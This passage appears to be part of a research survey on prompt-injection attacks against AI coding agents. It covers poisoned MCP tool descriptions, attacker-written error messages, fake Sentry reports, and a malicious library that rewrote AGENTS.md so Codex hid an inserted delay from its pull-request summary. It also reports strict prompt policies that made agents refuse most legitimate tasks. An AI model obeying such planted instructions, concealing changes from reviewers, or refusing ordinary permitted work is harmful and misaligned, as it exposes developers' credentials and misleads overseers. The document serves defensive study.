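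Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, averaging 46.7%. Descriptions that imposed an extra action as a general rule averaged 26.7%. The researchers suggest that a changed detail is harder to notice because the agent still calls the tool the user would expect.

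Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the attacker's instruction and did what the user had asked. That is good for the user but weak evidence of security, because the model gives no warning and might follow a better-written instruction.

Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. The four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which they tested with its reasoning mode on and off, support only part of this:

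| Qwen3 size, in billions of parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. Model size had no consistent effect, and the 14-billion-parameter model was the hardest to attack both with and without reasoning.

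The researchers also took attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. These texts succeeded only 0.1% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. They attribute this to a reply being the newest text in the context when the model reads it, so a bare instruction there gets attention, while a description is one of many and has to state when its instruction applies. Defenders therefore can't assume that a model that resists attacks through one channel will resist them through the other.

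*MCPTox* measured which call a model requested in a standard MCP setup rather than a commercial coding agent, so its rates leave out any protection a harness might add. The models it tested are also well out of date. Still, the attack worked with many kinds of genuine tools, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of one server.

### What scanning catches

Since a poisoned description is text, a developer can scan it before installing the tool. In the revised version of their paper, Xie and colleagues report that tool scanners caught their attack texts on all six agents. They add that they had not tried to hide the texts, so a more careful attacker might evade detection. The descriptions in the two-stage attack were also conspicuously long, at roughly 1,100 to 3,900 tokens.

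Filters that run alongside the agent did less well. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, recognised the command-running attack texts for four of the six coding agents and none of the texts that disrupted the tool format. The researchers also tested an instruction telling the model to check its tools for malicious content. Against the two-stage attack, this blocked all ten attempts in eight of the 25 combinations of agent and model, including Cline with GPT-5, where the attack had never worked even without the instruction. These trials sent the agents' instructions directly to the models instead of running the actual products, so the results are a rough guide.

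### Harmless tools in a harmful sequence

*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes attacks in which no single tool contains anything malicious for a scanner to find. Its main example uses two tools. The first checks a project's configuration file and writes a report to a temporary folder. It reads passwords but has no network access. The second reads a summary from a file and posts it to a team's web address. It has network access but no permission to read files that hold passwords.

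If the agent runs the checker and then gives its report to the notifier, passwords from the configuration file can leave the machine. The agent connects the tools, which never call each other, and the shared file carries the data between them. Chains of three or four tools can also pass data through environment variables, so checking each pair of tools may miss the route. Data can also move through the conversation, where one tool's output can become another tool's input.

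Shah and Kathrotia built 360 attack tasks covering eight kinds of harm, including leaked credentials, overwritten databases and altered CI jobs. Gemini 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash completed the harmful chain in 72.9% to 84.5% of trials when nothing restricted the tools. Five scanners that examine tools one at a time flagged none of them.

The zero is less surprising given that the benchmark consists of tools with no malicious code. It is also consistent with the scanners' success in Xie and colleagues' tests, where the descriptions contained open instructions to run a command. The result shows that approving each tool separately gives little information about what the tools can do together.

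The success rates don't measure how often agents stumble into harmful combinations during honest work, because the chain always needed an instruction from somewhere. Some tasks were routine work orders, such as a ticket asking the agent to check the configuration, assemble the report and post a summary. An agent that follows such a ticket is largely doing what it was asked, and its mistake is failing to notice what the report contains. Other tasks hid the instructions in repository files or error logs, which is closer to indirect prompt injection. The models also come from a single family. One might object that a checker that copies passwords into a temporary file is already faulty, although plenty of real diagnostic tools do something similar.

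Shah and Kathrotia's defence, CompGuard, gives each tool temporary permissions that expire when its call ends, and tracks where confidential values go. The operating system enforces the limits on files and network access. With CompGuard running, attack success fell to between 0.0% and 0.8%, and agents still solved 98.0% of ordinary developer tasks. When CompGuard treated a whole configuration file as secret because it contained one password, it wrongly blocked 10% of harmless work. Tracking individual settings reduced this to 2%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the attacks and the defence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than these figures.

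### When nobody has to persuade the model

All of these attacks depend on the model requesting a harmful action, but a malicious server can sometimes do harm without such a request. The test suite *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a vulnerable version of mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to MCP servers. The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-6514 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lets a malicious server run operating-system commands on the machine running mcp-remote. The model's judgement makes no difference because mcp-remote runs the commands itself. A software update can fix this kind of flaw completely, but no one can guarantee a complete fix for poisoned descriptions.

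An attacker may not need to exploit a flaw. Many MCP servers are programs that run on the developer's own machine, and unless something confines them, they have the developer's permissions from the moment they start. Xie and colleagues' malicious tool was a local Python script, so a real attacker in that position could put the harmful command directly in the script without involving the model.

This objection weakens the case that tool poisoning is a new danger in every setting, but it doesn't apply to a server that runs on somebody else's computer. Such a server can't directly access the developer's files, so its descriptions and replies may be its only way to reach them. The same is true of a local server inside a sandbox if the agent outside has wider access. Poisoned text may also get past a review that looks only at the code. An agent that can edit its own tool configuration could also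 connect a server that nobody reviewed.

For a local server, the first things to check are the code and what the operating system allows it to do. The developer usually can't inspect a remote server's code, so they have to limit what the agent can do with the text it receives. A review at installation covers only the descriptions the server supplied then, not the replies it sends later.

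## Error messages that tell the agent what to do next

A coding agent can hardly avoid reading error messages, even if it never calls an unfamiliar tool. When a test or service call fails, the error message is usually the best clue about how to fix the problem. In *CARI* (Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection), Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker writes that message. The boundary is between the team that controls a service and another team whose coding agent has to get its own code working with that service.

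Suppose the date-parsing function sends its dates to a calendar service that a different team maintains and an attacker controls. When the agent runs the test, the service rejects the request with a message containing harmful repair advice, and the harness appends that message to the context like any other result. The attacker hasn't touched the project, the agent's instructions or its list of tools. Xie and colleagues' two-stage attack also delivered a command in a reply, but it needed a tool description to lead the agent to the attacker's tool. *CARI* doesn't need one because the developer's own task leads the agent to the attacker's text.

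### Authority to report and authority to direct

If the calendar service reports that a request had no time zone, the agent should normally believe it, because the team that runs the service is in the best position to know. Fu and colleagues call this diagnostic authority and distinguish it from action authority, the right to decide what happens to the developer's files, credentials and shell. The calendar team has no action authority over another team's machines.

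Real error messages often report a problem and advise how to fix it. For example, an error about a missing time zone often includes a suggestion to add one, and most advice of this kind is good. A developer who read that the calendar service needed a private login key would probably wonder why, but the agent may simply fetch the key. Nothing else in the system is likely to block the command, because it runs under the developer's own account.

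The researchers assigned the service to one role and the local files to another, but they did not tell the models. An agent that followed the bad advice therefore did not know that the advice came from the wrong team. It might have done better if it had known who ran the service, but the researchers did not test this.

Fu and colleagues call their attack direct because a live service delivers the text in response to the agent's request. It is still indirect prompt injection as defined earlier, because the user never types the instructions.

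### Ten attacks on a to-do list

The researchers built a small to-do list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust as the test project. The agent had an ordinary task, such as fixing a failed validation test. The service behaved normally until the agent made a particular request, then returned an error message containing the attacker's advice.

Five of the ten attacks collected information or credentials, four changed the development environment (for example by installing an untrusted package), and one kept the agent retrying. The scoring was stricter than Liu and colleagues' partial matching of commands. A credential theft counted only if the exact dummy secret reached the researchers' server, and merely printing or describing a command did not count.

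With five models and 15 trials per combination, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. The programming language made almost no difference. The attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%). The average covers attacks of very different severity, from revealing the machine's network address to adding the attacker's key to a file of permitted logins. The first worked every time, and the second worked 80.3% of the time.

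Those trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. Fu and colleagues repeated the Python attacks on two commercial products with the same models. The attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Both products stopped every attempt to change file permissions or add a login key, but neither stopped any attempt to delete the agent's own history. This resistance depended partly on how the attacker worded the request.

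Claude's drop of 39 percentage points is another large difference between harnesses running the same model.

These rates come from one small application with synthetic secrets, and no person approved any commands. Several models were small or already superseded when the paper appeared. The paper is also a little unclear about the products' settings, calling them the defaults in one place and the closest available permissions in another. Fu and colleagues expect the attack to work in larger projects but do not claim the rates would stay the same.

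### The same text in a document, a log and an error

The most informative experiment kept the attacker's text byte-for-byte identical and changed only where the agent found it. The text appeared in a document about debugging the service, in a log about the current failure, or as the direct response to the agent's failing request. In each condition, the developer's task required the agent to read the relevant material, so it could not avoid the attack by not opening the file.

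| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 8.9% (4 of 45) | 2.2% (1 of 45) |
| Log | 35.6% (16 of 45) | 57.8% (26 of 45) |
| Direct error response | 93.3% (42 of 45) | 97.8% (44 of 45) |

Each percentage combines 15 trials of each of three attacks: collecting account information, stealing an API key and changing file permissions. The differences are far too large to be due to chance. In the API key attack, the document never worked on either model, while the direct response worked 93.3% of the time on both.

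The *CARI* results don't show that documents are safe. The attack messages read like reports from a test that has just failed, so they look out of place in a manual. An attacker targeting a manual would write text that belonged there, much as the planted text in AIShellJack fitted its rule files. *MCPTox* found a similar mismatch when it moved texts written for tool results into tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. The *CARI* comparison therefore measures both the influence of the location and how well the text suits it. A fairer test of location alone would let the attacker write the best text for each location.

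Even so, the comparison shows a problem with testing an agent through a single channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked safer than GPT-5.4-mini when the text was in a document, but less safe when it was in a log. A security team that planted test attacks only in documentation would have found a rate of 2.2% and probably considered that acceptable.

### Three kinds of amplification

Gumbley and Ryan warned that feedback loops amplify malicious instructions, but they didn't specify what grows. In *CARI*, three things grow. First, agents follow the same text more often when it answers something they have just tried. Second, each retry fetches the attacker's message again and uses more computing time. Third, the instruction spreads when one agent writes it into a file and another agent reads it.

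Only repetition and spread clearly fit the earlier definition of feedback amplification, since greater compliance requires no extra text from the attacker. The distinction matters because a limit on retries would cap repetition but would not stop an agent from obeying the first message.

A live service can also change its message as the attack proceeds. In one test, the service first had the agent collect the machine's network identity. After receiving it, the service requested details of other hosts in its next response and credentials in the one after that. All three models tested completed every stage in all 15 trials. An attacker could list the three stages in a poisoned document, but could not use the document to check that one stage had worked before requesting the next.

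### The cost of a hundred retries

In the retry attack, the service returns a message advising the agent to rebuild a cache and rerun the test. Rebuilding the cache does not help, because a bug in the service causes the failure. The message describes early failures as expected and specifies how many attempts to complete. Fu and colleagues tested this number at 50 and 100, and in successful attacks every model completed all the attempts.

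| Model | Tokens in an ordinary run | 50 rounds | 100 rounds | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,500 | 1.23 million | 2.7 million | 2.2 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,200 | 1.46 million | 3.5 million | 2.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,100 | 1.60 million | 4.0 million | 2.5 times |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3,700 | 1.88 million | 4.9 million | 2.6 times |
| Codestral-2508 | 9,500 | 13.2 million | 45.0 million | 3.4 times |

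On average across the models, 100 rounds used about 2,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary run. Codestral accounts for three quarters of those tokens, and without it the average would be about 740 times. The averages also exclude failed attacks, which ended early and used few tokens.

Doubling the rounds more than doubled the tokens because the harness resends the growing history at every step, so each round costs more than the one before. Let b be the number of tokens the model processes in the first round, and g the number that each round adds to the next. The total for n rounds is then

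```
T(n) = n*b + g*n*(n - 1)/2
```

Doubling the number of rounds doubles the first part, which grows linearly, and roughly quadruples the second, which grows quadratically. The total therefore grows by a factor of between two and about four, depending on which part is larger. For example, if b = 10,000 and g = 1,000, fifty rounds would use 1.725 million tokens and a hundred would use 5.95 million, about 3.4 times as many.

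Codestral's measured ratio is the same, so most of the tokens it used probably came from rereading a growing history. GPT-5.4-mini's ratio of 2.2 is close to linear, and the formula doesn't describe its runs well. Fitting the formula to its two totals gives growth of only about 100 tokens per round, less than the length of the attacker's message. The agent may have put several retries into one command, or the average length of a round may have differed between the two sets of runs. The paper does not explain the differences between models.

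A step limit bounds token use however persuasive the error message is. If the harness allows at most S calls to the model, and each call can process and produce at most L tokens, the run cannot use more than S × L tokens. Because the late rounds use the most tokens, stopping early reduces token use by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of rounds. In the illustration, stopping after 20 rounds, a fifth of the full run, would use 390,000 tokens, about a fifteenth of the full run's total.

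The research harness had no step limit, so the attacker controlled how long the loop ran. The commercial products did not reliably stop the loop either. The retry attack succeeded in 46.7% of trials on Codex and 80.0% on Claude Code. A low step limit would interrupt some legitimate jobs, which can also need hundreds of tool calls. A limit on consecutive repeats of the same failing command would interrupt fewer of them, though an attacker could evade the limit by varying the command.

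### Loops that need no attacker

Agents can also get stuck because of how developers write the surrounding software. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop, meaning a cycle of model calls, tool calls or handovers between agents that keeps using resources with no effective limit. The loop may stop on its own, but nothing guarantees this.

One example is a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a message asking for a real one and tries again. The code doesn't limit the number of attempts, and each one lengthens the history the model has to process. Another project asks a model for a plan and repeats the request whenever it cannot parse the answer. A model that keeps making the same formatting mistake could keep the program running and increasing the bill until somebody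 notices.

Popular agent frameworks, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, have settings that limit the number of steps. Developers sometimes omit these limits, disable them, or put them in the wrong place. For example, a developer might limit an agent to ten turns per run but let a separate evaluator restart it whenever the result is unsatisfactory. Without a limit on restarts, the total number of turns is still unlimited.

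Hou and colleagues built a scanner that looks for such cycles in source code and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. It flagged 74 possible failures in 6,549 public projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common types were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). In 65 of the 68 confirmed failures, the loop could run up charges for model use.

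The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the total, which is somewhat reassuring, but the real share may be higher because the count includes only loops that the scanner found. The reviewers confirmed the failures by inspecting code, which does not show how often the loops run away in use. The projects were LLM agents of many kinds, not specifically coding agents.

These loops matter for security because an outsider may be able to trigger one with ordinary input. In some programs, a document that repeatedly causes a parsing error would be enough, even if it contains no instructions to the model. A filter that searches for malicious instructions would miss such a document, but a properly placed step limit would stop the loop whether an attack or a bug caused it.

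### From one agent to the next

Fu and colleagues also tested whether an instruction could pass from agent to agent. The first agent received it in an error response, sent out a synthetic network address, and created a new test interface containing an equivalent instruction. A second agent, which shared no history with the first, ran that interface and did the same. With each of three models, the chain reached the researchers' limit of five hops.

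This shows that an attack can spread through files, and the researchers claim only that. They used the easiest of their ten attacks and made sure that each new agent ran the file the previous one had written. In a real project, a reviewer might reject the file, or no agent might ever run it.

Five successful hops are also weak evidence of how far a chain would normally get. If each hop worked 80% of the time, a chain would reach five hops about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so one complete chain per model could occur even if hops often failed. The number of affected agents would grow only if each compromised agent compromised more than one other on average. If two agents ran each file, growth would require a success rate above 50% per agent. If only one agent ran each file, the attack could pass from one agent to the next but could not multiply. Nobody knows the success rate or how many agents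 would run each file in ordinary projects.

The paper also tests one malicious service against ten agents belonging to different developers. On average, the service compromised 8.5 agents with GPT-5.4-mini, 9.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.9 with Codestral. Each agent faced a different one of the ten attacks, so these counts essentially repeat the average success rates. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, the percentages are identical to those from the main Python trials. The test confirms that a shared service can affect many people, as would be expected of any shared service.

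### When an outsider can write the error

*CARI* assumes that the attacker already controls a service inside the development workflow. In June 2026, the security company Tenet described an attack without this requirement, which it called agentjacking. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. Websites send these reports using an identifier that is public by design and only allows sending. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that anyone who finds the identifier can submit a fake error report to the website owner's Sentry account.

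The fake report imitates the layout of Sentry's own repair guidance. When a developer asks an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the attacker's command with the developer's permissions. No application failed, so the person who wrote the error lacks even diagnostic authority.

Tenet reported an 85% success rate, more than 100 real targets and 2,388 organisations with usable identifiers. These are the vendor's own figures, and news reports describe them differently. The Hacker News (2026) reports tests against more than 100 organisations, while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code. Both could be true, but it is unclear what the 85% is a percentage of. The 2,388 organisations may not all be vulnerable in practice, since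 somebody must connect a coding agent to the error reports and ask it to act on them for an attack to work.

According to The Hacker News, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one attack string. The filter is inadequate as a general defence, but Sentry has a point, because it can't easily verify reports from the public's browsers. It could label text submitted by outsiders more clearly to separate it from its own guidance. That would help somewhat, although models do not reliably act on such labels.

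Tenet presented a follow-up called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Sentry's own AI, Seer, processed the fake report and restated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, which the coding agent then trusted. This is another way for an attack to spread between agents, and it complicates defences that track where text comes from, because a harness that recorded only the immediate source would attribute the attacker's advice to Sentry.

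In another version, the attacker sent a request containing instructions. Cloudflare's firewall blocked the request but logged it word for word. An agent with access to the company's network settings then reviewed the blocked traffic and followed the instructions. Tenet reported that this attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. That success rate is higher than either log result in *CARI*, perhaps because the user had specifically asked the agent to deal with the log.

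### A setup error that was true

Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated a simpler attack in June 2026. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. One of the project's packages would not work until it was initialised, and its error message included the command to run. Claude Code ran the command, which started a setup script. The script fetched text from an internet record the attacker controlled and executed it, which gave the attacker remote control of the developer's account.

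Unlike the fake Sentry reports, this error was accurate. The package did need initialising, and running the command was a reasonable part of the job. A rule against following instructions in error messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from setting up many legitimate packages. The agent's mistake was running a script without knowing what it would do.

A human developer in a hurry could easily have made the same mistake, so the demonstration is not strong evidence of a weakness specific to language models. With an agent, however, nobody has to type the command or pause over it. Hall and Engelbrecht show that the attack can work, but they don't report the number of attempts or a success rate, so how often it works is unknown.

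They also go too far in claiming that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. Although the final command was not in the repository, the script that fetched and executed it was. A reviewer or scanner could reasonably flag any script that runs whatever text a remote server returns, even without knowing what that text will be.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports 0DIN's main recommendation, that agents should show both a command and what it will execute. The attacker can change the remote text at any time, so a harness that fetched it once for display and again for execution might run something different from what it had shown. To prevent this, the harness would have to save the text and run only the saved copy.

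### What a stricter prompt costs

Fu and colleagues tested two defences that only add text to the agent's standing instructions. One was a general warning that error messages and tool results may be unsafe. The other was a strict policy restricting specific kinds of action, such as accessing credentials, sending local information elsewhere and changing permissions. To measure how much the defences interfered with normal work, they paired each attack with a similar legitimate task.

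| Added instructions | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Strict policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning had little effect on Claude, whose rate without it was 98.0%. Muncaster reports that agents also ran Tenet's test code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. The strict policy blocked most attacks, but it also made the agent refuse four in five legitimate tasks, so the agent was of little use.

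Under the policy, 53.3% of attempts to delete the agent's history still succeeded with GPT-5.4-mini, while the agent completed none of the legitimate requests to delete old cache files. Neither model completed any of the legitimate requests to add a harmless test entry through the service, even though the task involved no secret. In these cases the policy seems to have made the agents wary of a whole type of work without teaching them to recognise an attack.

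The defense stopped every retry attack and let every legitimate task through. A demand to repeat a failing command a hundred times is easy to distinguish from a request to rebuild the cache once. Requests to read a configuration file are harder to judge, because honest and malicious ones look much the same.

Honest error messages are presumably far more common than malicious ones, which makes the trade-off worse. If one of 1,000 requests like those in the test were an attack, then at the rates for Claude the strict policy would probably stop it but would also prevent about 390 legitimate tasks. The policy would obstruct a smaller share of everyday work, because the legitimate tasks in the test were chosen to resemble attacks. But the 6.0% may be too favourable, because the researchers wrote the policy knowing which attacks it would face.

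Fu and colleagues suggest that the harness record which team's service produced a message and limit what that message can lead the agent to do. A message from the calendar service could then lead the agent to change the date function but not to access a login key. They haven't built this, and the hard part would be deciding which message caused a given action when the context holds dozens. Tenet's less ambitious advice is to require human approval for every command and block outbound network access by default. This isolation limits the damage when the agent is fooled. In 0DIN's demonstration, a complete block would have prevented the script from fetching the attacker's text.

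## A dependency that rewrote the agent's standing instructions

Blocking outbound network access does not stop an attack whose text is already in the project. In 2025, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, demonstrated such an attack against the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex with the agent's internet access turned off. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how a malicious software library wrote an AGENTS.md file and Codex followed the instructions in it.

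This was a demonstration by researchers, with no real victims. They wrote the library themselves and tried it on a program that prints a greeting. They don't report how many attempts they made, so the success rate is unknown.

### From library to pull request

The test program was written in Go and imported the researchers' library, which appeared only to return its input text. The developer asked Codex to change the greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI".

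When the library's code ran, it looked for an environment variable associated with Codex. If it found one, it wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project, and otherwise it did nothing more. So far this was a conventional attack. The code used the write access that any dependency has, so the attacker had the advantage of not needing to persuade a model of anything. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report in *Bad Memory* that in early tests they could not easily get Codex or Claude Code to overwrite its own instruction files by showing it malicious outside text.

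Once the file existed, Codex treated its text as standing instructions, even though a library had written the file. The text also included a claim that it took priority over anything the developer requested.

The agent then added a five-minute pause to the start of the program and, in a code comment, asked any AI summarising the change not to mention the pause. It opened a pull request, a proposed change that other people review before it joins the project, and the summary left the pause out. The file also contained instructions to ignore the developer's request but reuse its wording as the pull request's description. The greeting is still "Hello, World!" in the modified program that NVIDIA published, so the reviewer apparently received a description of a change the agent hadn't made.

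How much the attacker gained depends partly on when the library ran. NVIDIA describes it as running in the build step, which doesn't quite fit. The Go Blog explains that Go is deliberately designed not to run a package's code when someone fetches or builds it. The setup script in the test only resolved dependencies, and the published library writes the file from inside a function that the program calls. The file therefore probably appeared after setup, when the agent ran the program to check its work.

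### A summary the attacker helped to write

Reviewers often use a pull request's summary to decide which parts of the change need attention. Here the attacker's instructions had shaped both the code and the summary, so reviewers could not rely on the summary to check the code. NVIDIA says the code comment kept the pause out of the summary, but the main agent had also been told to conceal the pause, and the researchers did not test the comment and those instructions separately.

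The pause was still visible in the diff, the line-by-line record of changes. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex shows the user a diff at the end of each task. A comment telling AI summarisers to keep quiet would alarm most people who read it. During the disclosure, OpenAI asked NVIDIA about the visibility of the diff, and NVIDIA pointed to the limitations of manual review. Almost any reviewer would notice a pause in a ten-line program, but might miss it among 2,000 changed lines accompanied by a reassuring summary.

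The reviewer may also have been unable to see the cause. Git was not tracking the new AGENTS.md file, so the pull request could contain the pause without the instructions that caused it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises users to review the agent's work log as well as its output. The harness's own record of commands and edits is better evidence than the model's description of them.

### What clearing the conversation leaves behind

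Suppose the developer notices the pause, rejects the change and starts a new conversation. If r stands for the rule files and saved memories that the harness loads, the new context is

```
c_1 = h + d + r + u
```

As before, h is the harness's instructions, d the tool descriptions and u the developer's request. Clearing the conversation discards the earlier actions and tool results, including any poisoned ones, but it does not change r, which the harness reloads from disk.

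| Location of the attacker's text | Removed by clearing the conversation? | Further cleaning needed |
|---|---|---|
| An error message or other tool result | Yes | None, unless the agent copied the text elsewhere |
| AGENTS.md or another rule file | No | The file |
| A memory file in the user's home directory | No | The file, which may affect several projects |
| A comment in the source code | No | The comment, wherever the team has merged it |
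| A library that writes the rule file | No | The library and the file it wrote |

Deleting only AGENTS.md would not have been enough in NVIDIA's scenario, because the library would write it again the next time it ran in Codex.

A fresh cloud container removes more than a fresh conversation does, but it may not remove everything. Codex saves a container's state after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours. For business customers, everyone who uses the same environment shares that saved state, so a file that a package wrote during setup might reach a colleague's task. NVIDIA did not test this, and its own file probably appeared too late to be saved.

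Cisco researchers demonstrated a broader form of persistence in Claude Code, using a package from npm, the JavaScript package manager. During installation, which the user had approved, the package ran a script that overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine and changed a global setting to add the attacker's text to each new prompt. The changes survived a reboot. When the researchers asked where to keep an API key, the poisoned agent recommended a source file that the project would share, and gave no warning.

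Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50, which gives them less authority. The change did not stop scripts from writing to memory. According to Cisco, Anthropic's position is that scripts running under the user's account are allowed by design to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for vetting their dependencies.

### Refusing an instruction and removing it

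A model can resist a stored instruction and still leave it in place for the next session. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule in AGENTS.md, or Claude Code's equivalent, requiring every new Python file to include code that exposes the user's private login key. They then ran a coding task, an unrelated task and a second coding task, keeping the files between sessions. Each figure comes from ten trials.

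| Model | Followed the rule in the first coding task | Followed it in the second | Rule still in the files at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Opus flagged the rule as unsafe and left it in place every time. That protected the current session, but a user who later switched to a cheaper model would expose that model to the same text. The GPT models usually deleted the rule, which is safer here, but an agent that deletes instructions it distrusts will sometimes delete good ones. When Opus found a planted advertising rule in another file, it asked the user whether to remove it, which seems better as long as someone is there to answer.

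Haiku's rise from 60% to 100% may be an example of feedback through the project's code. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to a file containing the malicious code, which the first session left behind and which made the rule look like established practice in the second. This explanation is tentative because there were ten trials, and Haiku followed the same rule 80% of the time in a separate single-session test.

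GPT-5.2 also gave one planted instruction more authority than the attacker had given it. The researchers had put an instruction to install an outdated, vulnerable package in a project notes file, which the agent reads only if it chooses to. GPT-5.2 didn't install the package, but it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session.

Stored rules can also last through unrelated work. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to malicious rules in outside documents, removed the documents and began a new session with an ordinary business task. Agents that had stored a rule followed it in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In about 56% of cases, they did so while completing the user's task and behaving normally throughout. In a smaller test with Claude Code, four unrelated sessions between exposure and the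 task lowered the rate only from 70% to 60% with GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These figures do not measure how often an agent would store a malicious rule. The rates exclude agents that failed to store it, and the researchers' initial task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention. The tests also used models from 2025.

### Does control of the agent add anything?

NVIDIA reported its attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. Seven weeks later, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond what an attacker could already do with a compromised dependency and existing model APIs. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

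There is a good case for OpenAI's view, as there was for the same objection about malicious MCP servers on the developer's own machine. The library was already running code inside the project and could have added the pause itself. Because the program imports it, the library would also run wherever the finished program did, perhaps on a production server with access to customer data.

The case is weaker inside a locked-down container. Codex gives setup scripts internet access and any secrets the user has configured, then removes the secrets and, by default, the internet access before the agent starts work. A malicious package that runs during setup can steal the secrets then, so control of the agent adds little. NVIDIA's library probably ran later, when it had neither secrets nor internet access. The main thing that leaves the container at that stage is the agent's proposed change.

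The library could still have edited the source code directly, but its author would have had to write an edit that worked on a codebase they had never seen. The agent might also have noticed the unexplained edit and reported it. An attacker who controls the agent gets a change that fits the project and a summary that hides it.

OpenAI's point about model APIs also depends on network access. OpenAI presumably meant that malicious code could call a language model itself and have it write a tailored change. The code could do this on an ordinary laptop, but in a container with no internet access, the obvious model within reach is the victim's own agent.

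An attacker could gain in two further ways, although NVIDIA did not demonstrate either. Code that the agent adds belongs to the project, so it stays after the team discovers and removes the malicious library. And many dependencies, such as test tools and code formatters, never become part of the finished product, but an attacker who controls one could still get code into the product by steering the agent.

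OpenAI was right that the attack doesn't give anyone a new way into a project. Its view that the added risk was too small to justify any change was less convincing, at least for cloud tasks whose safety depends on isolation and review. OpenAI has since become more cautious about AGENTS.md. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that the security firm Novee found malicious instructions could persist in that file between automated stages in OpenAI's own repository. OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as an untrusted input.

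### Pinned versions, alerts and protected files

NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions and scanning them for malicious code. Pinning protects a team when a trustworthy package later releases a malicious version, but NVIDIA's library was malicious from the start, and a pin would have kept it in place. Go's public checksum database has the same limit. It ensures that everyone receives the same source code for a given version, as Google's *Supply chain security for Go, Part 2* (2023) explains, but that code can still be malicious. A pin can also be the attack itself. The rule that GPT-5.2 copied pinned an outdated package, which Opus 4.7 installed in nine of ten single-session trials.

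Alerts on unexpected changes to instruction files are more promising, because a project has few such files and they change rarely. They would work best if they identified the program that made the change, since a library writing AGENTS.md is much stranger than a text editor doing so. The agent may read the file seconds after it appears, so an alert has to pause the agent or at least hold the pull request. NVIDIA also suggests alerts for suspicious code such as time delays, but many legitimate programs contain delays, and the next attacker can use a different technique.

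NVIDIA also proposes having security agents examine pull requests before people do. These agents might well catch an unexplained pause, but they would also read the comments in the code, and NVIDIA believes a comment misled the summariser. So a security agent's approval shouldn't be enough to merge a change.

The most direct defense against this attack is to protect the instruction file. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three folders that Codex's default local sandbox makes read-only, including the one that holds Git's records. AGENTS.md is not on the list, so a command the agent runs can apparently rewrite it. Locking the existing file would not be enough, because Codex accepts AGENTS.md files in any folder and a malicious library can create a new one.

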